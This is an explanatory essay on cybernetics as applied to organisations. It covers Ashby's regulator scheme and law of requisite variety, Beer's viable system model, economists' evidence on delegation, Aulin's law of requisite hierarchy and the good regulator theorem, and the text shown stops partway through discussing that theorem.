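# Organisations and Governments as Cybernetic Regulators: Ashby's Laws, Beer's Viable System Model and the Governance of AI Developers

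## What a regulator is in cybernetics, and what would make an organisation one

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. Its central idea is the regulator, which is anything that senses events that would disturb some quantity and acts to keep that quantity within bounds. Thermostats and aircraft autopilots are regulators. From the 1950s onward, several writers argued that companies and governments are regulators too, and that general results about regulators therefore apply to them. Judging that argument requires a definition precise enough that an organisation could fail to meet it.

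The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Cybernetics* (1948), named the field after the Greek word for a steersman, which is also the source, through Latin, of the English "governor". Most of the definitions and proofs that matter for organisations come from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, whose *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) develops them with little more than elementary algebra. The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* lists Wiener, Herbert Simon and Stafford Beer among the people he influenced. Beer, a former production controller of a steelworks, applied cybernetics to management. *The Viable System Model* (Beer, 1989) dates the start of his work to 1947, when he began a year in charge of an army unit of 180 illiterate soldiers and came to suspect that the individual men and the unit as a whole shared the same regularities. He developed this idea into the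 viable system model, his account of the five functions an organisation needs to keep a separate existence. The political scientist Karl Deutsch applied cybernetics to the state in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). Seibel (2012), in *Berechnendes Regieren*, calls that book a change of paradigm in the history of machine-like models of politics, some three hundred years after Thomas Hobbes modelled the state on geometry and mechanics.

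### Ashby's scheme

A laboratory water bath may have to stay between 36 and 37°C. If someone pours in cold water or a draught crosses the surface, a thermostat switches the heater on until the temperature recovers. Ashby describes this and every other case of regulation with four letters.

D is the disturbance, an event that would move the temperature out of range if the heater did nothing. R is the regulator, which selects a response. T is the environment, everything the regulator must take as given: the volume of water, the walls of the vessel, and the way heat moves through them. T determines what outcome a disturbance and a response produce together. E stands for the essential variables, the quantities that must stay within limits for the system to survive or count as successful. The water bath's only essential variable is its temperature, and its acceptable set is the range from 36 to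 37°C.

Ashby explains the logic of regulation with a game. D picks a row of the table below, R sees which row it is and picks a column, and the letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose that only *a* is acceptable. R can get it every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If R plays the same column whatever D does, all three outcomes eventually occur. The table represents T, since neither player can change it. Regulation in this sense is a rule that pairs disturbances with responses, and the rule is good to the extent that its outcomes are acceptable.

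The same table lets R force *b* every time, or *c*. Nothing in the regulator determines which outcome to aim for, so Ashby adds a controller, C, that sets the target. If R regulates perfectly, C has complete control over the outcome whatever D does. Throughout Ashby's book, the goal comes from outside the regulator. He writes that before anyone can discuss regulation, "we must know what is important and what is wanted", and he applies this to an industrial plant as well as an animal.

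His examples go well beyond laboratory apparatus. In one, the regulator is a railway signalman, and the disturbance is the pattern in which trains arrive at his section. His responses are the settings of signals and points, T is the geography and mechanics of the line, and the acceptable outcomes exclude collisions. The description would still fit if the signalman were replaced by a control room with shifts, managers and a rule book, which is much of the scheme's appeal to students of organisations.

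Ashby also gives a way to tell a good regulator from a poor one. If two water baths face similar disturbances for a day, the better one will have a temperature record so flat that nobody could work out the disturbances from it. Similarly, a family with a skilled provider may live through hard times without noticing them. A company would pass this test if an outsider could not tell from its delivery times when a supplier had failed.

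But a flat record is weak evidence of regulation on its own. There may have been no disturbance, or the environment may have absorbed it without help, which Ashby's mathematics allows for. To credit the regulator, one has to know what would have happened if it had done nothing. An engineer can find out by unplugging a thermostat, but nobody can easily switch off a finance department to run the same test.

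Some defences work without selecting a response to each threat. Ashby contrasts the tortoise, whose shell blunts many different blows, with the fencer, who wears no armour and has to watch his opponent and parry each thrust. An organisation's large cash reserve works like the shell, and a treasury team that moves money as events unfold works like the fencer. The theory of regulators mostly concerns active defences like the fencer's, because only these depend on information.

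### Variety

Ashby used variety, the number of distinguishable elements in a set, to compare regulators with the disturbances they face. The series c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a has twelve letters but a variety of three. Variety can also be measured in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of that number. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits. The logarithm is convenient because independent varieties can then be added. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick (3 bits) but not their sex, while his wife can distinguish only their sex (1 bit). Together they can distinguish sixteen classes of chick, or 4 bits.

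Variety is the number of states an observer can distinguish, so it depends on the observer. A semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions, has 64 combinations, but a distant observer who cannot tell which arm is which can distinguish only 36. Similarly, a head office that reads monthly totals from its factories may be unable to distinguish conditions that look quite different on the shop floor, because they can produce the same total. Ashby's law of requisite variety, a theorem about such counts, is that a regulator with too few distinct responses cannot hold the outcome steady.

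### Acting on the disturbance and acting on the error

In the game, R sees D's move before the outcome occurs. Some real regulators work this way. A mouse runs for its hole when a cat appears, before the cat can injure it. Ashby also gives an economic example, in which traders cable ahead so that a port can prepare for a ship with a perishable cargo. This anticipatory regulation needs a channel that carries news of the disturbance to the regulator before the disturbance does its damage.

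An ordinary water bath has no such channel. Its thermostat cannot detect an approaching cold flask, so the heater comes on only after the temperature has begun to drop. Feedback is correction triggered by an error already present in the outcome. Wiener's example is a ship's steering engine, in which any difference between the positions of the wheel and the tiller works the valves that drive the tiller, until the difference is gone. This makes the steering largely independent of the load on the rudder.

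Ashby deduces from the scheme that a regulator working only from errors cannot be perfect. It receives information about disturbances only through their effect on the essential variables. The steadier it holds those variables, the less information it receives, and if it held them perfectly constant it would receive none. Partial success is often enough, because most essential variables move from healthy to fatal by degrees. An animal gets thirsty gradually, so a small water deficit can prompt it to drink before it dies. But if the first error is already a disaster, a regulator that relies on feedback responds too late to prevent it.

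Delay can also make a mechanism unstable. Wiener notes that if there is a lag in the loop and the correction is too strong, the rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots the other way, and the swings can grow until the mechanism breaks down.

Despite these weaknesses, feedback has the large advantage of working without anyone having to identify the cause. The body makes more red blood cells when its tissues lack oxygen for a long time, whether the cause is high altitude or certain heart diseases. An organisation that monitors its results can likewise begin to correct for events that nobody forecast, provided that the harm shows up in what it measures while there is still time to act.

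### Regulators and regulatory agencies

In everyday English, a regulator is a government body that makes or enforces rules for an industry. "Regulatory agency" is a safer name for such a body, because whether it is also a regulator in Ashby's sense is a question of fact. An agency that imposed identical conditions on every firm, and never changed them whatever happened in the industry, would always use the same column of the table. Its rules might still do good, as a shell does, but it would not be selecting responses. Even a company with no legal authority over anyone can regulate its own stock levels in Ashby's sense.

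### Three readings of the claim

Taken literally, "an organisation is a regulator" means that the organisation belongs to the same class of things as the water bath. Ashby's definitions permit this because his cybernetics studies what an object does, regardless of what it is made of. A hospital regulates its waiting times if its responses vary with the disturbances it meets and keep waiting times inside a limit that they would otherwise cross. Evidence can refute this literal claim, which applies to one variable at a time. A company might regulate its cash balance closely and its accident rate hardly at all.

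A more cautious version holds only that an organisation and a known regulator share a formal structure. Beer defended this version most fully. He writes that comparisons between a brain and a firm begin as simile and metaphor and may grow into analogy, where understanding one system helps explain the other. They become scientific when the investigator builds a rigorous model of each system, in which a single element can stand for many details of the real thing, and then finds that the two models match element for element. For example, apples falling in an orchard and weights dropped from the tower at Pisa share a structure, which is a model of gravitation. Beer insisted that his own comparison of organisms with organisations was "not by way of analogy", because he had framed his rules for any system capable of independent existence. He was in effect using shared structure to argue for the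 literal claim.

Beer himself points out a weakness in his argument, which is that any system maps on to any other under some transformation. Ashby used to remark that the Rock of Gibraltar is a good model of the brain if you care only about extension in space and time. A match therefore proves little until someone shows that it preserves the relations that matter. Beer accepts that nobody can prove a model and offers falsifiability as the criterion. He reports that his structure held as he and others mapped more systems on to it, but people who look for a fit have a good chance of finding one.

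Critics also objected that organisations consist of people, who have free will. Beer replied that roles constrain what people do, and that the model concerns how an element functions, whoever fills the post. He granted exceptions, having known businesses to fail after losing one man, who in his example accounted for 85 per cent of sales. His reply deals well enough with people who leave, but less well with people who stay and pursue their own aims, which no part of a thermostat does. Ashby was more cautious about such parallels from the start. He wrote that each of two related sciences can offer the other suggestions, but neither can prove laws for the other.

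In the most modest sense, calling an organisation a regulator is just a useful way to describe it. Berrisford (2019), in *Some commentary on Ashby's cybernetics*, quotes Ashby's *Design for a Brain*, which defines a system as any set of variables that an experimenter chooses to watch, as distinct from the real machine. On this view, someone who describes a ministry as a regulator has chosen what to measure. Berrisford also gives a reason to doubt that the description suits companies especially well: most business activity is progressive, meaning that it carries an order or a project through to completion rather than holding a level steady.

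Ashby answered that kind of objection with the example of a searchlight following an aircraft. The searchlight swings through a wide range of angles, but the angle between the beam and the aircraft stays at zero. Likewise, a firm that aims to grow by 5 per cent a year can be holding constant the gap between its sales and a rising target. The answer is sound, but it makes the claim that an organisation is a regulator too easy to satisfy, because an ingenious observer can find something that almost any behaviour keeps constant. The claim has content only if someone names the variable and its limits before looking at the organisation's record.

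How much of the theory applies to an organisation depends on whether it is literally a regulator or is only usefully described as one. Ashby's law is about the possible arrangements in a table and, as he insists, does not depend on experiment. If an organisation's situation really has the form of that table and meets the theorem's conditions, the law constrains the organisation however talented its staff are. If the description is merely useful, the law can only suggest ideas about the organisation.

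### The parts an organisation would need

Berrisford lists three components of a typical regulator: receptors that sense change, a control centre that determines the response, and effectors that carry it out. An organisation that regulates something needs all three, plus the goal and the feedback loop from Ashby's scheme.

- A range of responses, meaning actions that it can actually carry out and that lead to different outcomes. Ashby's examples of this part failing include a stuck rudder and a man who has lost an arm.
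- A usable model or rule that pairs situations with responses. It may sit in a manual, in software or in the habits of experienced staff.
- Information about the disturbance or the error, and about the present state of whatever the organisation is trying to steer. A signalman in fog knows perfectly well that there is fog. His trouble is that he cannot tell where the trains are.
- A goal, in the form of limits on particular variables. The maker or user of a water bath sets its range. In a company, Beer observes, shareholders, employees, managers and customers all have different answers to the question of what business they are in.
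- A way to correct error, with a path from results back to decisions that is quick enough to matter and not so forceful that it sets off the swings Wiener described.

An organisation can have all these parts without their working together. Wiener agreed that communication holds society together and that feedback processes run all through it, but he found in the body politic an "extreme lack of efficient homeostatic processes", meaning processes that keep conditions steady. He rejected the belief that free competition steadies a market, arguing that games with many players tend to produce shifting coalitions and betrayals. He thought small, close-knit communities did better because public opinion reaches everyone in them, whereas in large ones the powerful own the means of communication and can shield themselves from public opinion. Some of his friends hoped that cybernetics could remedy social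 problems, but he called those hopes false.

Wiener based his case on game theory and observation, without measurements, and it concerns markets and whole societies. A firm with a payroll and a chain of command may regulate better. But Wiener also argued that social statistics come in short runs under changing conditions, so it makes little sense, for example, to pool figures for the steel industry from before and after the Bessemer process. This makes it hard to show that a company or a government regulates something, because the water-bath test requires many similar disturbances while everything else stays much the same.

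## How many responses a regulator needs, and the case for delegation

Ashby's best-known theorem, the law of requisite variety, sets a minimum on how much the outcome varies when disturbances are many and responses are few. In simple cases Ashby thought the law "intuitively obvious and hardly deserving statement". For example, a press photographer who meets twenty subjects that differ in light and distance needs at least twenty camera settings to get negatives of uniform density and sharpness. Management writers have drawn much larger conclusions from the theorem, above all that organisations facing varied conditions should delegate. Whether those conclusions follow depends on exactly what Ashby proved.

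### Nine disturbances and three responses

The proof uses the game from the previous section, in which D picks a row and then R picks a column. Ashby's table, shown here with its columns reordered, gives D nine moves and R three.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | f | f |
| 2 | f | k | e |
| 3 | a | m | k |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | c | q |
| 6 | m | h | h |
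| 7 | d | j | d |
| 8 | j | a | p |
| 9 | h | l | n |

No letter occurs twice in the same column of the table, though letters may repeat along a row, as *b* does in row 4. So if R always plays the same column, D's nine moves produce nine different outcomes, and R can bring two disturbances to the same result only by changing its move.

Suppose R must keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible, and it doesn't matter which outcomes they are. In row 1, R can get *k* by playing α. Column α contains only one *k*, so R must switch to β to get *k* again in row 2. In row 3, γ gives a third *k*. R has now used all three columns, so row 4 must produce a different letter. By the same reasoning, any one outcome can cover at most three rows, so nine rows need at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes. A table with r rows and c columns likewise leaves at least r/c outcomes, rounded up to a whole number.

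R may not be able to reach that minimum. In this table, row 4 offers only *b*, and row 5 offers only *c* or *q*, and none of these letters appears in any other row. The best R can do is five outcomes: *k* in rows 1 to 3, *b* in row 4, *c* in row 5, *h* in rows 6 and 9, and *j* in rows 7 and 8. Having enough responses is therefore necessary for good regulation but not sufficient. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, adds that a controller also needs a tight enough connection to its target and sole control of the variables it is trying to steer. An engineer can usually arrange both for a machine, but a company does not have sole control of its sales, which also depend on its competitors, its customers and the weather.

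The minimum number of outcomes falls as R gains moves. With one move, R has to accept nine outcomes, and with two, at least five. R needs at least nine moves to hold the outcome constant. Ashby summarised this as "variety can destroy variety". An organisation that can tolerate several outcomes needs fewer responses. If it faces nine disturbances and can accept three outcomes, it needs at least three responses. A courier firm that promises delivery "before noon" has an easier regulation problem than one that promises ten o'clock.

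### The law in bits

Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. Let V(D), V(R) and V(O) be the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes, all in bits. Then:

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

In the example, V(D) is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and V(R) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. At least 1.58 bits must remain, which corresponds to the same three outcomes as before. *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (Shadab, Cody and colleagues, 2025), which restates the law for systems engineers, points out that if R has more variety than D, the right-hand side is negative and the minimum is zero.

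In one of his exercises, Ashby uses a ship's controls to estimate how much disturbance the ship faces. Its telegraph can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds, and its wheel can take one of fifty positions every second. Together they can transmit about 6.3 bits a second. These controls have normally been enough to keep a ship safe, so the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten it cannot normally vary by much more than 6.3 bits a second.

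Counting states gives the same weight to a daily nuisance and a once-in-a-century flood. For disturbances that keep arriving with different frequencies, Ashby therefore restated the law in terms of entropy, the mathematician Claude Shannon's measure of average uncertainty. H(D), H(R) and H(E) are the uncertainties about the disturbance, the response and the outcome. H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who already knows the disturbance. The condition on the columns becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), which means that for any fixed response the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The proof has three steps:

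1. The joint uncertainty of D and R splits in two ways, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).
2. By the condition, the right-hand side is no greater than H(R) + H(E|R), which is the joint uncertainty of R and E.
3. A joint uncertainty never exceeds the sum of the separate ones, so this is in turn no greater than H(R) + H(E).

Rearranging gives the general law:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

The term H(R|D) matters for organisations because varied responses help only to the extent that they depend on the disturbance. Suppose four disturbances are equally likely, so that H(D) is 2 bits, and the regulator picks one of two responses by tossing a coin. H(R) and H(R|D) are both 1 bit, so they cancel and the minimum stays at 2 bits. Similarly, if a company's managers handle identical complaints in different ways, that variety does the company no good. Ashby recalls in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications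 for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958) that he found the law before noticing that it was related to Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove.

However, entropy can be a poor guide to safety. If one disturbance makes up 97 per cent of cases and three others make up 1 per cent each, H(D) is only about 0.24 bits. A regulator with a single fixed response could do well by this average measure, but any of the three rare disturbances could destroy it.

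### When one response covers several disturbances

The whole argument rests on the condition that no outcome repeats within a column. Another of Ashby's tables, again with its columns reordered, breaks it:

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ | R plays δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | a | b |
| 2 | a | d | d | a |
| 3 | a | a | a | d |
| 4 | a | b | b | d |
| 5 | b | a | d | d |

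If the target is *a*, R can play α against moves 1 to 4 and β against move 5. Two responses then hold the outcome constant against five disturbances, where the simple formula would require five. If D never plays 5, R can always play α without seeing D's move. Ashby also describes a butler who does not know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry, so the butler can please whoever arrives by serving sherry to either man or gin to Mrs B.

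Ashby extended the theorem to cover such cases. If an outcome can occur up to k times in a column, then:

V(O) ≥ V(D) − log₂ k − V(R)

In the entropy version, a constant K replaces log₂ k. In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn interpret K as buffering, the reduction in variety that happens without any selected response. The tortoise's shell and the firm's cash reserve both contribute to it. Their own example is a bacterium with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, which it uses to find food and avoid poisons in an environment of many different dangers and opportunities.

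Heylighen and Joslyn conclude that a popular version of the law, that a controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, is false as a general claim. Shadab and colleagues nevertheless present a similar version as Ashby's main result and treat the inequality as a second, less-cited result.

A shop that refunds any faulty product deals with thousands of different faults in one way. The number of responses a company needs therefore depends on how many disturbances call for different treatment after stocks, reserves and standard procedures have dealt with the rest. Listing everything that might happen to the company would not give this number.

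### The dictator's one man-power

Ashby thought the law of requisite variety would be most useful where intuition fails. By that law, he argued, Hitler's power of regulation "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more", though people commonly said that his control over Germany was total. Ashby left the claim to be tested later, and said its chief virtue for the time being was that it was exact and uncompromising.

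In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces an army of ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million in all. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. Even if he knew everything the enemy was doing, his orders could match less than 4 per cent of the army's variety.

But generals and dictators act through other people. A dictator's order of a dozen words can set thousands of officials to work, each deciding whom to arrest or which farm to search. Ashby's statement holds if R stands for the dictator alone, but if R stands for the whole apparatus of the state, "one man-power" badly understates its variety. The officials supply the added variety themselves, because their decisions depend on facts that they can see and the dictator cannot.

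Ashby distinguishes the controller, who sets the target, from the regulator, who deals with the disturbances. This helps to explain how a dictator can still be so powerful. Choosing one of eight policies takes only 3 bits, so he can determine a country's direction with very little variety of his own if his officials regulate well and pursue the target he has set. He cannot adapt the policy to each case himself, or check more than a small fraction of what is done in his name. But he can reduce the variety he has to deal with by banning parties, newspapers and travel, which leaves the population with fewer things to do that would need a response. Ashby's remark is therefore right about one man's capacity to respond, but it does not measure his power well. It is also less exact than Ashby made out, because he did not give a figure in bits for a man-power.

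### Whether the law is a tautology

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's concept "not a generally applicable law but a limited tautology". Dewhurst argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may overlook good options when they design a controller. Dewhurst still accepts it as one strategy that is useful in certain situations.

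Ashby would have agreed with part of this. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. No new device could overturn it. Every theorem is a tautology in the sense that it follows from its definitions and assumptions, but theorems are still useful. An auditor, for example, can use arithmetic to show that a set of accounts cannot be right.

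The bacterium and the refund policy fall outside the theorem's conditions, so they do not contradict it. Many other situations also fall outside those conditions, which is why Dewhurst's practical warning is sound. A manager who believes that every new kind of disturbance demands a new kind of response will not think of holding more stock.

The reasoning can also become circular if an analyst counts two disturbances as different only when they need different responses. A regulator would then need as many responses as there are disturbances simply because of how the analyst counted them. To learn anything about a real organisation, the analyst has to count disturbances, responses and outcomes separately.

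A system's variety, the number of its possible states, is hard to calculate. A system with N yes-or-no variables has 2ᴺ possible states, so twenty variables give more than a million. A large business may keep track of thousands of kinds of variable, and Berrisford calls the resulting variety incalculable. He thinks the measure works only in relation to a particular interest. For example, a thermostat may have a dial marked from 0 to 100, but it distinguishes only two conditions, above and below the set temperature, because it has only two actions.

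Some researchers have still tried to make the idea measurable. Lowe and Tinker (1976), in *The Architecture of Requisite Variety*, end their analysis of how enterprises control themselves by translating their model into observable quantities and the instruments to measure them. The systems researcher J. D. R. de Raadt published an empirical study of the law in 1987. Such studies can establish whether an organisation's situation has the form of the table, and whether too few responses explain its failures better than poor information or confused aims do. They cannot confirm or refute the theorem, which rests on mathematical proof.

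### Attenuators and amplifiers

A manager nearly always faces more variety than one person can match. Beer wrote at length about two ways to close the gap. An attenuator reduces the variety that reaches the manager, which lowers V(D) in the formula. An amplifier increases the variety of the manager's responses, which raises V(R).

A restaurant's fixed menu is an attenuator, because it reduces everything a customer might want to eat to a choice among a dozen dishes. Order forms, appointment systems and minimum order sizes work the same way. A manager who trains ten assistants and lets them act on what they see has an amplifier, and so does one who hires specialist contractors.

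De Raadt (1992), in *Cybernetic Filters and Management Information Systems*, proposes attenuators for the reports that managers receive. These filters are meant to spare managers from activity that does nothing to restore balance, keep out the noise in what he calls the "customary heaps of computer printouts", and send each disturbance to the level that can best deal with it. Only the last aim involves more than cutting the volume of information. For example, a filter that keeps a trivial stock variance from the chief executive should still deliver it to the storekeeper.

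An organisation's structure can itself make regulation easier. Achterbergh and Vriens compare Beer's model with the theory of de Sitter, who looked for structures that both attenuate disturbances and amplify the organisation's potential to regulate. For instance, a factory might give one team all the work on one family of products. The team would meet fewer kinds of order than a department that handles a single step for every product, and it would have more ways to fix a problem because it controls the whole job.

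An attenuator does harm when it removes a distinction that called for different treatment, as when a restaurant's order slips have no space for allergies. An amplifier fails when the responses it adds do not depend on the disturbance, as the coin-tossing example showed. According to Berrisford, Beer also ran into another obstacle, because nobody can control a target while other people can also move it. Berrisford's remedies therefore include not only attenuation and amplification but also better flows of information, a tighter connection between controller and target, the removal of rival controllers, and the division of control among several more or less independent ones.

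Writers disagree about how much variety an organisation should have. On Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn advise maximising internal variety, because the disturbances a system might meet are unlimited. Berrisford denies that the law implies this and prefers a "lean controller" that knows only what it needs to. He imagines a government that records whether each citizen is rich or poor and communist or capitalist, although its only policy concerns rich communists. It distinguishes four states where two would do. He also observes that unused data are often of low quality. Berrisford's position is more convincing, because spare responses cost money to maintain and the theorem does not account for costs. A firm may still be wise to pay for responses it does not need today, but it would need an estimate of likely disturbances to decide how many.

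### From the law to delegation

The usual advice drawn from Ashby's law is to delegate where conditions vary. Suppose a company has ten branches, and each independently faces one of eight local conditions. Each branch contributes 3 bits, so the company faces 30 bits, or about 1.07 billion combinations. If head office sends every branch the same instruction, chosen from a list of eight, it has only 3 bits of response. At least 27 bits of variation must then remain in the results, provided that different combinations of conditions always produce different results under the same instruction. If each branch manager can choose among the eight responses, the company has 30 bits of response and could in principle hold all ten results steady.

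Head office could match this without delegating, by learning the condition of each branch and sending it a separate instruction. The law concerns how many responses the company has, regardless of who chooses them. The case for delegation needs the further premise that head office cannot take in so much local information, or cannot act on it in time. That is often true, but it depends on how well the company communicates and does not follow from the law, so better communication could make it false.

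The example also shows that delegation is unnecessary if all ten branches always face the same condition, because the company then faces only 3 bits and one instruction to everyone is enough. The example leaves out two costs of delegation. The first is that branches may get in each other's way, for instance by bidding against one another for the same supplies. Berrisford points out that the kidneys and the liver regulate the blood without sharing information, but they adjust different things, the kidneys water and mineral ions and the liver glucose. Parents and teachers who try to influence the same child may work against each other. The second cost is that a branch manager may use the new freedom for private ends. This cannot happen in Ashby's game, because R always plays for the target.

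Shadab and colleagues reach a related conclusion about engineered systems. They divide a system into a core, the elements that are identical at two points in time, and a periphery, the elements that have changed. They argue that new information must enter through the periphery, so adaptation starts there. This claim is true by definition, because anything that adapts has changed and therefore belongs to the periphery. Its appeal is that it resembles the advice to trust the people nearest the customer. Their biological example, with slow-changing DNA as the core and the nervous system as the periphery, illustrates the terms but does not test whether organisations do better when they adapt at the edges.

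### Evidence on delegation

Several groups of economists have measured what happens when organisations delegate. None of them set out to test Ashby's law, and they measured who has authority, without counting disturbances or responses. Their results can support or undermine the advice to delegate, but not the law itself, which is a theorem.

The evidence that most closely matches the advice comes from the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) compared two predictions. On the "localist" view, turbulence makes local information more valuable, so decentralised firms should cope better. On the "centralist" view, bad times call for tough decisions that only headquarters will take. They used survey data on firms in ten OECD countries and data from government records on US establishments. Both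 datasets recorded how much power headquarters had given local plant managers before the recession.

Firms that had delegated more did better than centralised ones in the sectors that the crisis hit hardest. The researchers identified those sectors by their export growth and the durability of their products, since buyers can put off replacing durable products. They also found support for the localist view when they measured turbulence by how quickly products came and went and by the volatility of share prices. Neither managers' fear of bankruptcy nor changes in the cost of coordination explained the result.

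A follower of Ashby would predict roughly this pattern, because delegation helped where conditions were changing most. The firms had chosen their structures before the crisis, so they cannot have decentralised in response to it. But firms that choose to trust their plant managers may differ in other ways that help in a recession. Aghion and colleagues' finding is about the average firm in bad times, and they also state that decentralisation will be the wrong choice in many environments.

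An experiment can deal with the problem of choice by deciding who gets authority. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The allocation of authority in organizations*, worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, to run one on about 600 officers in 26 districts who buy supplies for government offices. These officers normally need monitors to approve their purchases. The researchers shifted authority from the monitors to some of the officers, offered others performance pay, gave a third group both, and changed nothing for a fourth.

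Autonomy alone reduced the prices that officers paid by 9 per cent, with no loss of quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect, except for officers whose monitor did not cause delays.

The experiment is good evidence that delegation caused the savings, but weaker evidence for Ashby's reason to delegate. If the officers gained mainly by fitting their purchases to varied local conditions, the effect should have depended on how varied those conditions were. The researchers report that it depended on how obstructive the monitor was. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from removing a bad supervisor, which is closer to removing a rival controller than to adding responses.

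The researchers' VoxDev article on the experiment, *Autonomy*, concludes that elaborate checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places, and suggests greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards. It adds that lasting autonomy might attract dishonest people to the job, but might also improve the quality of applicants for monitoring jobs. The experiment could not settle this because it studied officers already in post.

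Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, surveyed management in Nigerian civil service bureaucracies and combined the results with independent engineers' assessments of how complete those bureaucracies' 4,700 public projects were. Completion rates were higher where officials had more autonomy and lower where managers relied more on incentives and monitoring.

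The 2013 working-paper version of *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in autonomy was associated with project completion rates 18 per cent higher, and the same increase in incentives and monitoring with rates 14 per cent lower. These differences matter in a service where 38 per cent of projects never started. According to Rasul and Rogger, incentives did harm because they were badly targeted while officials had many tasks, and because subjective appraisals left room for dysfunctional responses.

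The Nigerian figures are correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since a ministry might tighten its monitoring because its projects are failing. Rasul and Rogger's explanation also has little to do with a shortage of responses. Officials who neglect one duty because another affects their appraisal may have all the responses they need but use them to pursue the wrong target.

The studies in Pakistan and Nigeria both found that less control from above can improve results, but neither examined whether the gain grows with the variety of local conditions. Aghion and colleagues did examine this, and their results support the advice to delegate. A direct test would count the situations that staff at each site have to treat differently and the responses they can actually use, then check whether delegation helps most where headquarters falls furthest short.

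### Aulin's argument for hierarchy

The same mathematics can also support the case for more levels of management. In 1979 the Finnish cyberneticist Arvid Aulin published his law of requisite hierarchy. Under this law, the weaker the available regulators are on average, and the less certain their responses, the more levels of regulation an organisation needs to get the same result, if it can get that result at all.

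Ashby's table shows why this is plausible. Suppose an office faces 64 kinds of disturbance, nobody in it has more than four responses, and the no-repetition condition holds throughout. Front-line staff can reduce the 64 disturbances to 16 outcomes at best. If a supervisor treats those 16 as disturbances and adds four responses, at least four outcomes remain, and a third level with four more responses could reduce them to one. If front-line staff had eight responses each, two levels might be enough. With 64 each, they would need no supervisor for this purpose.

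Three colleagues of equal rank with four responses each also have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 joint responses if they coordinate, so the arithmetic alone does not require anyone to be in charge. Hierarchy is one way to coordinate, and it has the advantage that each level deals only with what the level below leaves unsolved. But it takes time, and the upper levels can correct only the errors they find out about.

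So under Aulin's law the case for delegation still holds, but only if the people who receive authority are able to use it. The law also gives a reason to ask what each level of supervision contributes. In Punjab, the monitors who held up approvals until the end of the year were an extra level that did little to correct the officers' mistakes, and removing some of the monitors' authority saved money. If the officers had been untrained, or the monitors had been catching serious errors, the same reform might have raised prices.

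## Whether a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates

A branch manager with plenty of responses still needs a rule for matching them to situations. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that the best such rule is always a model of the thing being regulated. They wrote that this result, the good regulator theorem, changed the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory". Management writers have cited it ever since as proof that managers need good models of their organisations. The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title suggests, mainly because of what it means by "model".

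### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has three variables. S is the state of the system being regulated, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome. S and R together determine Z, as the row and column did in Ashby's game. Each state occurs with a known probability. A regulator is a list of conditional probabilities, p(R|S), the chance of each response in each state.

Conant and Ashby begin with Ashby's usual standard of success, which is keeping the outcome within acceptable limits. In their proof, however, the best regulator is the one that minimises H(Z), the entropy of the outcome.

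Suppose a walk-in clinic gets 10 patients on a low day, 20 on a normal day and 30 on a high day, and each kind of day is equally common. Its rota can assign one, two or three nurses. The outcome is the number of patients per nurse:

| Demand | One nurse | Two nurses | Three nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Normal | 20 | 10 | 6.7 |
| High | 30 | 15 | 10 |

If the rota assigns one nurse on low days, two on normal days and three on high days, every nurse always has ten patients and H(Z) is zero.

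If the manager tosses a coin on normal days to choose between two nurses and three, nurses have 10 patients each on five-sixths of days and 6.7 on the rest, an entropy of about 0.65 bits. Shifting probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy, so the manager can lower it by always choosing two nurses on normal days. The same argument applies to any regulator that produces different outcomes at different times in the same state. A regulator that minimises the entropy of outcomes must therefore produce a single outcome in each state.

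The regulator may still vary its responses where this doesn't affect the outcome. If Ann and Ben can each handle a low day alone, the manager can choose between them at random. Conant and Ashby regard such variation as unnecessary complexity. Always sending Ann removes it without changing the entropy. Doing the same for every state makes the regulator a function from S to R, so the simplest of the best regulators respond to each state in one fixed way.

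Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators can be just as successful, so even on their own definition the word "every" in their title goes too far. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, also questions whether the regulators Conant and Ashby pick out are the simplest, since removing random variation may take a designer more work than leaving it in. A clinic, for example, might find it easier to send whichever nurse is free.

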